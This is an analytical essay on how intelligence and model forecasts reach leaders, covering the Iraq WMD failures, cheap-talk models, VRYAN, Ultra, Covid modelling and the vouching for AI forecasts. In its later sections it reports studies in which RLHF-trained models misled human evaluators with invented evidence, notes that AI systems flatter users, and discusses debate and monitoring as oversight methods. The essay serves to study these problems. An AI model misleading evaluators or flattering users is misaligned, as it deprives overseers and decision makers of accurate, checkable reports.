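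Part of this criticism was that articles in the President's Daily Brief were too short to express much doubt, and their attention-grabbing headlines left no room for any. The commission also found that frequent reports on one topic seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from the same source. For example, suppose a president thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that one report should double the odds. Five independent reports would raise the odds from 1:1 to 32:1, or about 97%. If all five come from one source, the odds should be only 2:1, or about 67%.

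Almost everything the agencies believed about the mobile facilities came from one man, an Iraqi defector in Germany code-named Curveball. German intelligence debriefed him and kept the Americans at a distance, so CIA analysts worked from reports of the German interviews. His account was made up, and the commission faulted Defense Department collectors for failing to vet him and analysts for trusting stories that matched what they already believed. After the October estimate, serious doubts about him became known within the agencies but never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was then removing weak material from his speech to the United Nations. The head of the CIA's European division later said he had warned the agency's leaders, who said they did not remember being warned.

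Powell's speech also drew on a source whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had officially discredited almost a year earlier. The original report stayed in circulation, and no common rule required the agency to recall it or reissue it with a warning. The commission called this even less defensible than the reliance on Curveball. Analysts who went back to the original report could build on it without learning that the agency no longer believed it.

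The dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes shows what can happen to a dissent. Most US intelligence agencies thought Iraq was buying the high-strength tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and investigators concluded after the war that rockets best explained the purchases.

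The estimate recorded the dissents, but few people read the arguments for them. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary. A White House official had said in 2003 that President Bush and his national security adviser did not read footnotes in a 90-page document. But the journalist Murray Waas reported in 2006 that a one-page summary for Bush did mention the disagreement over the tubes. More people may therefore have known that agencies disagreed than knew why. That matters because someone who reads "most agencies" may judge by the number of agencies on each side, without knowing that the Energy Department, which dissented, employed the government's leading centrifuge experts.

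The British government's public dossier on Iraqi weapons, published in September 2002, left out caveats from the secret assessments behind it. The Joint Intelligence Committee had told ministers that its intelligence was limited, but Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in the dossier's foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier also stated that Iraq could deploy such weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that this probably meant battlefield munitions. Lord Butler's official inquiry, the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), found that leaving out clear warnings about the limits of the intelligence was a serious weakness, and that readers may have thought the intelligence fuller and firmer than it was. The inquiry found no sign that anyone had bent the committee's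 secret assessments to suit policy.

The commission likewise found no evidence that political pressure had changed the American assessments, and the analysts it interviewed all denied that it had. But the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, according to a passage quoted on SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. Cirincione (2005) also points to evidence in the commission's own report that two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" after questioning Curveball's reliability. This pressure from managers may help explain why the doubts were not passed on, but it does not explain the headlines, the repetition or the missing recall rule, which would have misled readers even in a perfectly honest agency. The agencies later revised their sourcing rules.

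### Fitting the briefing to the president

Briefers also adjust to the person they are briefing. *Getting to Know the President*, the CIA's own history of these briefings, by John Helgerson, a former head of its analysis directorate, describes how the agency has changed their length, timing and delivery from one president to the next. Two months after the Bay of Pigs, at the request of Kennedy's military aide, the CIA began a short daily booklet that would fit in a breast pocket. Lyndon Johnson paid it little attention, so in December 1964 the agency replaced it with the President's Daily Brief, timed for his evening reading. During Richard Nixon's transition the briefs came back unopened, and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, controlled much of what Nixon saw. George W. Bush liked to go through the material with a briefer in the room.

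Much of this tailoring makes sense, since a brief that nobody reads is useless. But a pocket-sized booklet has less room for dissenting views, and a gatekeeper like Kissinger is one more person who can shorten or reword the judgment. A president briefed in conversation can ask what an analyst meant, but nobody can later check which points the briefer stressed.

Briefers adapt to leaders' tempers as well as their reading habits. In December 2017 *The Washington Post* reported that President Trump's briefers sometimes left intelligence on Russia out of the oral briefing if it might anger him, and included it only in the written text. Trump preferred listening to reading, so he may never have taken it in, however accurate the text was.

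### What an adviser with an agenda can credibly say

The Chiefs did not want to intrude on the CIA's operation, and Bissell wanted it to go ahead. Advisers often have their own aims, even when the leader doesn't pressure them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such an adviser can tell a leader who knows about those aims.

Suppose the president must decide what share of the army's reserves to send to the border. The share that would be best for the president is the "truth" in the model. It is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The briefer knows it and the president does not. The briefer wants a share higher by an amount b, perhaps because he would lose his job over an undefended border but not over a wasted deployment. The president knows b but cannot check what the briefer tells him. Each man's loss is the square of the gap between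 the share the president chooses and the share that man wants.

If b = 0.1, the briefer wants the president's estimate to be 0.1 above the truth, so the president cannot rely on exact reports. If he took them at face value, a briefer who knew that the truth was 0.5 would report 0.6. If he subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the briefer would report 0.7, and so on.

Vague messages can be credible, because with only a few messages available the smallest exaggeration is a large one. Suppose the briefer reports only whether the truth is below or above a cutoff x. On hearing "below", the president chooses the middle of the lower range, x/2. On hearing "above", he chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. The cutoff is stable only if a briefer who knows that the truth is exactly x does not care which message he sends. His ideal is x + 0.1, so that must lie halfway between the president's two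 choices:

x + 0.1 = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = ¼ + x/2

Therefore x/2 = 0.15, and x = 0.3. The president sends 15% of the reserves when he hears "below 0.3" and 65% when he hears "above 0.3". If the truth is 0.25, the briefer wants him to send 35%. That is closer to 15% than to 65%, so the briefer truthfully says "below 0.3".

A third message would not be credible. Applying the same condition at every cutoff makes each range 4b, here 0.4, longer than the one below it. Three ranges would need lengths of more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1. Even two messages are not guaranteed, because the briefer has no reason to say anything meaningful if the president ignores him.

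The president's average squared error is about 0.083 with no advice and 0.031 with the two messages. If he let the briefer decide, the error would be b², or 0.01. In this example he would do better to hand over the decision than to take advice on it, though an elected leader has other reasons to make the decision himself.

So a vague phrase may be the most a leader can believe from an adviser with an agenda. But the model only partly fits the Bay of Pigs, because both people in the model know exactly what "above 0.3" means, whereas Shoup and McNamara could not have agreed on what "fair chance" meant.

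In Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), subordinates distort their reports because of how their manager judges them. She wants them to find things out but can only assess a report by comparing it with her own impression, so they are rewarded for guessing that impression. Suppose the president privately puts the chance of a border crossing at 30%, and the briefer knows this but has seen an estimate of 70%. If the president rates briefers by how closely they match his view, reporting 30% is best for the briefer's career, and the president learns nothing. A briefer with only a vague idea of the president's view would move the estimate part of the way toward it.

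The president in this model may reward agreement even if he doesn't enjoy flattery, because he wants good briefers and has no other way to recognize them. If he stopped rewarding agreement, briefers could safely be honest, but they would have less reason to work hard at finding out the truth.

### Adding people to the chain

Most analysis passes through several people before it reaches a leader. *Hierarchical Cheap Talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to a chain of advisers who each have their own aims. As long as nobody picks messages at random, an intermediary can never improve what the leader learns. If the first adviser reports only that a number is below 0.3, the next can pass that on or merge it with another message, but cannot recover the exact figure. The order of the intermediaries makes no difference in these cases, so moving the most biased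 one earlier or later does not help.

*Communication via a Strategic Mediator* (Ivanov, 2010) showed that an intermediary with the right bias can help the leader. If the intermediary sometimes randomly blurs what the expert reports, the expert loses less by being honest and may reveal more.

How much an intermediary helps depends on the gap, b, between what the expert and the leader want. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) found in *Mediation, Arbitration and Negotiation* that even an ideal intermediary cannot reduce the leader's average squared error below b(1 − b)/3. For b = 0.1 that is 0.030, barely better than the 0.031 from direct advice. For b = 0.3, direct advice conveys nothing and leaves the error at 0.083, while the best intermediary can reduce it to 0.07. It would be hard to justify another layer of officials for gains this small, especially since real officials do not choose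 their biases to suit the leader.

### When the source is an AI and only the briefer has interests

Some AI systems flatter their users. But even if a system reported what it found and had no stake in the decision, uncertainty absorption would continue, because it does not depend on anyone's interests. The AI would reduce its documents to a number, the briefer would reduce the number to a phrase, and a president could still misread the phrase, as Kennedy did.

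Crawford and Sobel's result also holds here, with the briefer as the informed adviser. If his bias b is 0.1, he can credibly send at most two messages, however good the AI is. The president's error would be 0.031 whether the AI was perfect or could tell only if the truth was below or above 0.3. Money spent on a better forecaster would be wasted unless the president could also check what the briefer said about its forecasts.

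Briefers will keep acting as yes-men as long as the president rates them by how much they agree with him. An AI makes this problem easier to fix because someone can compare what the briefer said with the AI's original estimate, and later with the outcome. Human analysts' drafts allow this too, but an AI can produce a numerical estimate for every item.

Ivanov's argument for an intermediary no longer applies, because the intermediary helped by making a biased expert more honest, and the AI in this case has no bias to correct. Within these models, the president would do best to get the estimate directly from the AI. But the models assume that the source knows the truth and that the leader understands the message. A briefer can help when those assumptions fail, by noticing that the AI has misread an intercept or by explaining what 70% refers to.

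Another 2010 paper by Ivanov, *Informational Control and Organizational Design*, suggests a less obvious remedy, giving the adviser less precise information. Suppose the AI tells the briefer only which quarter of the scale the truth is in. If the president believes the briefer, he will choose the middle of that quarter (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 or 0.875). A briefer who learns that the truth is in the second quarter expects it to be 0.375 and would like the president to choose 0.475. That is closer to 0.375 than to 0.625, so he reports the second quarter honestly. The same reasoning holds for the other quarters, and the president's average squared error falls from 0.031 to about 0.005.

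This works only if the briefer cannot get a more precise answer. If he could rerun the system with a narrower question and learn that the truth was 0.24, he would want 0.34, so he would report the second quarter even though the truth was in the first.

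## What happened when leaders relied on sources and models they could not inspect?

In the early 1980s the KGB sent the Soviet leadership scores from a secret computer model, and the CIA tested a bargaining model on foreign governments. Allied commanders in the Second World War acted on German messages without knowing how they had been deciphered, and British ministers ordered lockdowns in 2020 partly because of projections from epidemic models. In each case someone had to relay the results to the leaders, and several of the failures happened at that step.

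### VRYAN and the Soviet war scare

In the 1970s, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began work on a computer model of the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of strength between the superpowers. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The fullest public account of it is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. The US government declassified most of the report in 2015.

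According to the board, the model contained about 40,000 weighted elements reflecting the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labor and currency reserves. The program scored Soviet power on a scale where the total power of the United States was 100. KGB specialists thought the Soviet Union was safe from an American first strike at 60, though they would have liked 70. They regarded 40 as the danger line, and by 1984 the score was 45.

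A score like this can fall for different reasons. Suppose it starts at 60. If American strength grows by a third and Soviet strength doesn't change, the score falls to 60 / 1.33 = 45. It also falls to 45 if the Soviet Union loses a quarter of its strength and American strength doesn't change. A leader who saw only "45" could not tell an American arms buildup from a Soviet decline, and neither would show that Washington meant to attack. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they treated a measure of relative strength as a warning of war.

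The KGB persuaded the Politburo, the small committee that ran the country, to approve the project by advising that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without a model. The same organization built the model, supplied much of the data and regularly briefed the Politburo on the results. The advisory board suspected that the approach appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

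In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB and later led the country, told KGB officers that the new American administration was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered KGB stations abroad to look for signs of these preparations. The collection program had the same name as the model, often shortened to RYAN. Its watch lists eventually included blood drives, slaughterhouses and the movement of gold and rare paintings. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new.

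None of the KGB political officers working on the task in London believed an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The station sent alarming reports anyway because Moscow kept asking for them. In March 1984 it took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow as a top-priority message "of strategic importance". Headquarters praised a report about a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. Field reports usually left out their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could easily have mistaken a newspaper story for secret intelligence.

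*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a CIA monograph, cites a former KGB officer in Washington who wrote that information from the program went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. Nothing suggests that the books also included the officers' doubts.

The evidence for the London story is fairly strong. It comes largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain and whose account included KGB documents. The evidence about the computer is weaker. The advisory board had not seen the individual data elements and qualified most of the details with "reportedly". It wrote that even innocuous items went into "the data base", but it did not show that they changed the score. It also repeated a claim, from a source that censors have blacked out, that Moscow would attack within weeks if the score fell below 40. But the board found no evidence that the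 Politburo had based any contingency plan on the model, and it could not tell how much the scores influenced Soviet leaders.

The computer may also have been less capable than the KGB claimed. According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, was skeptical when he heard about the Soviet effort. He remarked that, in Soviet experience, plans to use computers risked never being carried out.

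The board's most important inference was that Soviet leaders really feared an attack. In November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to practice releasing nuclear weapons, and Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, an American general, recommended against raising American readiness in response. He did not know how worried Moscow might be, and the board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". American analysts had dismissed the Soviet warnings as propaganda in their 1984 estimates. The board thought those estimates were far too confident but admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge.

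Even if the fear was real, the model may have reflected it more than caused it. Fischer points to memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 and to American naval and air operations close to Soviet territory, both of which would have worried Soviet leaders even without the model.

Unlike superhuman analysis, VRYAN had no record of success. It was supposed to warn of an attack that never came, so nobody could show that it was better than an experienced diplomat. People had also chosen its weights, and someone at the KGB could presumably have listed them. The trouble with its inputs is more relevant to AI. A modern system might detect that a cable repeated a newspaper story, but only if it had the newspaper too. It could not detect that the officer who wrote the cable did not believe its contents.

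### Policon and FACTIONS

The CIA's model was much smaller, and an analyst could follow its basic reasoning by hand. Political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed the model, which treats political decisions as the result of bargaining among groups. From 1982 the agency used a commercial version called Policon, and it also had an in-house version called FACTIONS.

For each group with a stake in a decision, a country expert estimates what outcome it wants, how much influence it has and how much attention it gives the issue. In a simplified version, influence times attention gives the group's weight. The forecast is the weighted median, the position at which the running total of weights passes half. Suppose an analyst wants to know what the neighboring government in the border example will do, on a scale from 0 (withdraw the army) to 100 (a full invasion):

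| Group | Position | Influence | Attention | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | 10 | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |
| President's office | 40 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Army command | 80 | 80 | 0.8 | 64 |

The weights add up to 150, and half of that is 75. The finance ministry contributes 36, and the president's office brings the running total to 86, which is past the halfway point, so the forecast is 40, which might mean a limited raid. If the analyst decides that the president's office is distracted and halves its attention score to 0.25, its weight falls to 25, the total to 125 and the halfway point to 62.5. The first two groups then add up to only 61, so the forecast jumps to 80.

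The full model adds rounds of bargaining in which groups press each other to change position, but it takes the same kinds of inputs. A briefer who had worked through the table could tell a leader that this forecast depends on how closely one office is paying attention.

Stanley Feder, a CIA political analyst who worked with the model, assessed it in a 1987 article in *Studies in Intelligence*. By then, teams at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council had applied it to scores of questions in more than 30 countries. Feder compared the results with forecasts that analysts had made in the usual way. The agency's own analysts normally supplied the model's data, so the comparison tested reasoning more than access to information.

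Feder reported that the model's forecasts and the traditional ones were both accurate about 90% of the time, but the model's were more precise. An analyst might correctly forecast that a government would cut its deficit, while the model also gave the size of the cut. By Feder's count, the model hit the "bull's eye" twice as often. He also reported that when the model's forecasts contradicted those of the analysts who had supplied its data, the model was right every time.

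The 90% figure became the best-known evidence for the model's accuracy, but it is weak evidence on its own. The analysts had the same hit rate, and a hit rate depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Someone who always forecast "no change" could do well on questions about governments that seldom change course. Feder was also assessing a tool he had helped to introduce, and outsiders could not examine the classified forecasts on which the figure was based.

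The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research led to superforecasting, objected that a CIA report could not settle the matter. He wanted peer-reviewed tests in which different methods competed openly. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, replied that such tests existed. He and others had published hundreds of forecasts in peer-reviewed journals and books, generally before the outcomes were known, and his model had usually beaten its rivals. He acknowledged that other models did better in a larger 2006 test on European Union decisions, but added that his newest model beat them on the same data. That is weaker evidence because the outcomes were already known, and his own standards for a good forecasting method include predicting outcomes that are still unknown.

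Policymakers mostly received the model's results in written intelligence reports, and it is unclear how often the reports mentioned a model. A reader who learned that the analyst and the model agreed might have treated them as two independent opinions, although the model's data had come from analysts. Bueno de Mesquita quotes Feder as saying that such methods did not spread further at the CIA because the agency thought of an analyst as someone who writes reports and regarded people who used models as "methodologists".

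Those analysts could still answer a policymaker's questions, because they knew why they had rated the army's influence at 80. They could also change the rating and see how that affected the result. An AI forecaster that reads thousands of documents has no comparably short list of inputs.

### Ultra and Churchill's box

Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, especially German messages decrypted at Bletchley Park in England. Commanders could not inspect the method because it was a closely guarded secret. At first the British disguised the decrypts as reports from Boniface, an invented spy with a network of agents in Germany. This protected the codebreakers, but officers who had learned to distrust spies discounted some of the best intelligence of the war. Hiding a source's identity can therefore lead people to trust it too little as well as too much.

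The British later let a small number of commanders and staff officers into the secret. Special Liaison Units, small teams posted to the main headquarters, received the messages from Bletchley over their own cipher links. Their officers were mainly couriers and guards. They took each message to someone on the approved list, waited while he read it, then took it back and destroyed it. The American officers who did this work in Europe from 1944 had a larger role. They trained at Bletchley, compared the decrypts with other intelligence and briefed their generals on what they thought it meant.

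Strict rules governed how a commander could use Ultra. If he knew about a target only from Ultra, he could not attack it until something else, such as a reconnaissance flight, had given the Germans another explanation for how he had found it. He could not quote a decrypt in his orders or go anywhere he was likely to be captured. The rules worked, in that Germany kept using the ciphers until the end of the war and the public did not learn the secret until the 1970s.

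The rules against acting on Ultra alone, the intelligence from decrypted enemy messages, may have weakened the defense of Crete in May 1941. Before the German airborne attack, General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the defense, received unusually full details of the plan. He still kept many of his troops facing the sea, and the Germans took the vital airfield at Maleme. Some historians think he misread a decrypt about the much smaller seaborne force. His son argued that the rules had stopped him from moving troops based only on Ultra.

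In August 1940 Winston Churchill ordered that the intelligence authorities should not sift and digest this material before he saw it, and that he should have the original documents. In September he asked for all the decrypts every day. There were soon far too many for one person to read, so Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, sent him a selection in a locked box. Churchill was reading the originals, but he still depended on someone else to choose them.

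Reading the original decrypts helped Churchill understand the codebreakers' value. When four of them wrote to him in October 1941 to plead for more staff, he ordered his officials to give them what they needed at once. But reading the decrypts also encouraged him to overrule people who knew more about the battlefield. In May 1941 he read a decrypted report by General Friedrich Paulus, whom Berlin had sent to North Africa to restrain Erwin Rommel. Paulus described exhausted troops who were short of supplies, and Churchill pressed General Archibald Wavell, his commander in the Middle East, to attack. The main attack, in June, failed within three days.

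The decrypt was genuine, but Paulus was urging caution on his superiors. Churchill could not learn from the report how well the Germans would defend prepared positions or whether the British tanks were ready. An experienced military analyst might have pointed this out. A leader who consults an AI system without a briefer present takes a similar risk today.

Overconfidence in Ultra hurt the Allies again in 1944, when some staffs had come to assume that it would reveal any major German attack. The Germans kept most of their planning for the Ardennes offensive off the radio, and the attack surprised the Allies that December.

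Decrypts were much easier to check than an AI forecast, where a wrong estimate of 70% looks the same as a right one. If the codebreakers had used the wrong settings, the result would have been gibberish, so a page of readable German was good evidence that the method had worked. A commander could then judge the contents from his own experience.

### Epidemic models in Britain

During the Covid-19 pandemic, several teams of British scientists modeled how the virus would spread. A modeling committee called SPI-M-O agreed on a consensus statement based on their results. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) considered that statement alongside other evidence and agreed on its own advice. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, chaired SAGE and presented the science to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. Heather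 Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, writes in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) that SAGE's job was to give decision makers a single source of scientific advice representing a consensus across disciplines.

A consensus estimate can hide what kind of uncertainty lies behind it. Suppose two teams estimate R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. One team says 0.8 and the other says 1.2. Starting from 1,000 infections, the first team expects about 330 new ones in the fifth round of transmission, and the second expects about 2,500. If a committee averages the estimates and reports an R of 1, it implies 1,000 new infections in every round, which neither team expects. Reporting a range of 0.8 to 1.2 is better, and is closer to what SPI-M-O did. But a minister who hears the range still cannot tell whether both teams are unsure or two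 confident teams disagree.

SAGE's consensus was supposed to include how certain the advice was and why. Vallance and Whitty told the inquiry that they agreed on the vast majority of occasions and could explain their disagreements to decision makers. Hallett quotes Johnson's view that they "did an excellent job" of presenting the science in a form politicians could use. But Vallance wrote in his private notes from 2020, which the inquiry's lawyers read out at a hearing, that Johnson was "bamboozled" by the models, so Johnson may have been satisfied with briefings he did not understand.

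Ministers outside Johnson's circle had less access to the scientists. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, complained that in the early weeks she and her colleagues could not question SAGE's scientists directly, and she set up a Scottish group to interpret the advice. Public health experts in Scotland also often lacked direct contact with ministers. Nick Phin, a director at Public Health Scotland, told the inquiry that people interpreted what they had heard and then reinterpreted it to fit the questions they faced.

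In Wales, the public health agency normally spoke to ministers only through the chief medical officer. Mark Drakeford, the first minister, told the inquiry he could not rule out that his government would have acted differently in early 2020 if it had heard the agency's view more directly. Hallett found that the agency has no complete record of the advice it gave in that period. The agency began writing formal advice notes only in October 2020, so nobody can fully check what happened to its earlier advice on the way to ministers.

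Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that the government also did not share its policies with the modelers or tell them what it would count as a successful outcome, openDemocracy reported. That made their work harder, because an epidemic model is most useful for comparing policies. Modelers who don't know which policies are possible, or how to weigh deaths against closed schools, must guess or leave the comparison out. In a statement on the inquiry's findings, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett called SAGE's advice high-quality but said that the lack of clear objectives had limited its work.

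Ministers repeatedly told the public that they were "following the science". Hallett found that this falsely implied that they based their decisions on SAGE's advice alone, and that some scientists suffered abuse and threats as a result. The phrase presented political choices as scientific conclusions. It also hid disagreement. On March 12, 2020, three scientists who took part in SAGE exchanged emails dissenting from government decisions. The public could read them only in 2023, when the inquiry released them as evidence under the title *Emails between Jeremy Farrar, John Edmunds and Neil Ferguson (SAGE)* (2023).

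An audience might not learn where a model came from even when scientists presented it themselves. On October 31, 2020, as Johnson announced a second lockdown, Vallance showed the public a slide of winter scenarios, one of which reached about 4,000 deaths a day. The scenarios were several weeks old, and newer results from the same team were lower. The UK Statistics Authority, the official watchdog, criticized the government for using such figures without publishing the data and assumptions behind them.

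Those involved still disagree about whether the advice or ministers' use of it was at fault. Hallett found that by mid-March 2020 ministers had received "clear and compelling advice" and should have acted sooner. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, rejects the inquiry's account. He said in a statement reported by the BBC that experts had been "completely wrong" on most of the big questions at the start of 2020 and had advised the government to do almost nothing. The two accounts partly concern different weeks, and the advice changed quickly in March. A dated record of what each adviser said, and how sure they were, would settle more of this disagreement than relying on people's memories.

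Ministers could have called in the modelers and asked why two teams disagreed, an option they would not have with many AI systems. The teams had also built their models separately, so their agreement was real evidence. But the models had no record of outperforming the best human experts on a new virus, so ministers had less reason to defer to them than to a proven forecaster.

Hallett said that "the evidence suggests" a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. This figure, the inquiry's best known, must itself come from a model, because nobody can observe what would have happened with an earlier lockdown. In her statement, Hallett gave no range and did not mention a model.

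## How can a briefer vouch for analysis too difficult to check?

Suppose a briefer tells the president that, according to an AI system, the army across the border has a 70% chance of attacking within 60 days, and the president asks why he should believe it. The briefer cannot redo the analysis, because it draws on several thousand documents. He could answer that he has followed the system's reasoning and it seems sound, that its past forecasts on similar questions were accurate, or that his staff have tested the system much as an intelligence service tests a human agent. Each answer gives the president some reason to trust the forecast, but the briefer's own judgment of the reasoning is weaker evidence than it appears.

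### Following the reasoning

Most AI systems will explain an answer on request, and the explanation usually reads well. But a system can write a good explanation for a wrong answer, and it can get better at this through a common training method in which people rate its answers and it learns to produce answers like those they rated highly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how training a model on human approval affects people's ability to catch its mistakes. Evaluators received a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The training barely changed how often the model was correct. But on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. On programming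 problems, where they had ten minutes and could run the code, it rose from 30% to 48%.

The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and made its arguments more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which revealed the mistake. Evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them, so less effort doesn't explain the result. The models were small and are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. But the time limits are still realistic, because a briefer preparing a dozen items before dawn may not have ten minutes for each.

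A briefer could instead read the reasoning a model writes out while it works, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what frontier models are doing.

A briefer could also hear a second AI argue against the analysis. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technical subjects, in experiments with 507 people. About half of them started with a false belief about the subject. Participants who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 41% correct to 58%. Others questioned a single copy, which was told to defend the right answer in some sessions and the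 wrong one in others, and they went from 51% to 49%.

The single adviser resembles an AI that explains its own forecast, except that the AI normally argues for the answer it rates as most likely, so its choice of answer is some evidence that the answer is right. Debate also left people wrong 42% of the time. Of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right, so confidence helped to show which judgments to trust. Combining people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65%, but discussing the debate in a group did not improve it.

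In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker AI model judge answers. The critic could agree with an answer if it found no fault. It helped in three of five model pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the disagreement without checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

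Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the tasks were programming and logic puzzles, where objections are easy to test. Still, the finding suggests how a briefer could use another AI system. Suppose the second system objects that the fuel deliveries near the border happen every spring. The briefer can look up last year's deliveries to test the objection, which would help the president judge the forecast more than hearing only that another system disagreed.

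Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. In a "prover-verifier game", one model writes honest solutions, another writes convincing solutions with wrong answers, and a weaker model learns to tell them apart. As the weaker model improves, the honest solutions have to become clearer to convince it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues in which this training also made solutions easier for hurried people to check. But the resulting model was right on about 60% of grade-school math problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

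In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this loss of accuracy by dividing the work. One model solves the problem, and a "translator" rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the answer. On their math test, the translated answers were right 56.9% of the time and the original ones 57.0%. A model trained in the older way scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

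These methods all relied on problems with known answers. The answer to the border-crossing question won't be known until the 60 days are over, when the president no longer needs it. A translator's explanation of why 70% could be right may also differ from how the first model arrived at that figure.

### Knowing the record

A briefer who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning can still find out how often the system has been right. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) imagine a policymaker who feels misled by one estimate and wants a reason to believe the next. Unlike an inquiry into the one mistake, a record of many forecasts can provide that reason.

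Intelligence agencies seldom keep such records, but researchers built a good one in Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a probability from 0 to 10 chances in 10, but they left these numbers out of the finished reports. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged whether the events had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both judged.

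The analysts were on the right side of even odds in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. It breaks down into three parts:

0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (calibration error) = 0.074

The uncertainty term is the score a forecaster would get by giving the overall frequency of such events every time. The discrimination term, which is the improvement from distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, is 76% of the uncertainty term, whereas the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock managed about 20%. The calibration error came mainly from underconfidence. The analysts would have scored better if someone had changed every 75% to 90% and every 25% to 10%.

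A briefer who knows about a bias like this can correct for it, but only for that source. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies against borrowing the correction without studying their own forecasts, and add that readers may already be adjusting for the bias, in which case it would be corrected twice. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. It found no sign that easy questions were the main reason for the good results.

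Much of the analysts' work could not be scored this way. Of the 3,881 judgments in the reports, a quarter were explanations and 15% were conditional forecasts. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were too vague to clearly judge right or wrong. A record of this kind would cover only one of the president's questions about the border, whether the army will cross.

This method would suit an AI system, since it can give a probability every time and a program can store it with the date. Reconstructing probabilities later from a report's wording, as Lehner and colleagues had five readers do with old reports, is less reliable. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on a later study that used a similar approach, found that such readers' numbers closely followed their own opinions about the questions.

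How many forecasts does a useful record need? Suppose a system has made n forecasts at 80%. Even if it is perfectly calibrated, the share that come true will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). A common rule of thumb is to take a gap seriously once it reaches two standard errors. For a gap of ten percentage points, that means:

2 × √(0.16 / n) = 0.10, so n = 0.16 / 0.05² = 64

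With 64 forecasts, the briefer should expect about 51 to come true and should start to worry if fewer than 45 do.

Many records are shorter than this, and a short record can make a source look better calibrated than it is. In the ten reports that Lehner and colleagues scored, readers put 34 events at 80%, and 28 of them (82%) happened. A source whose 80% forecasts came true only 70% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of doing at least that well.

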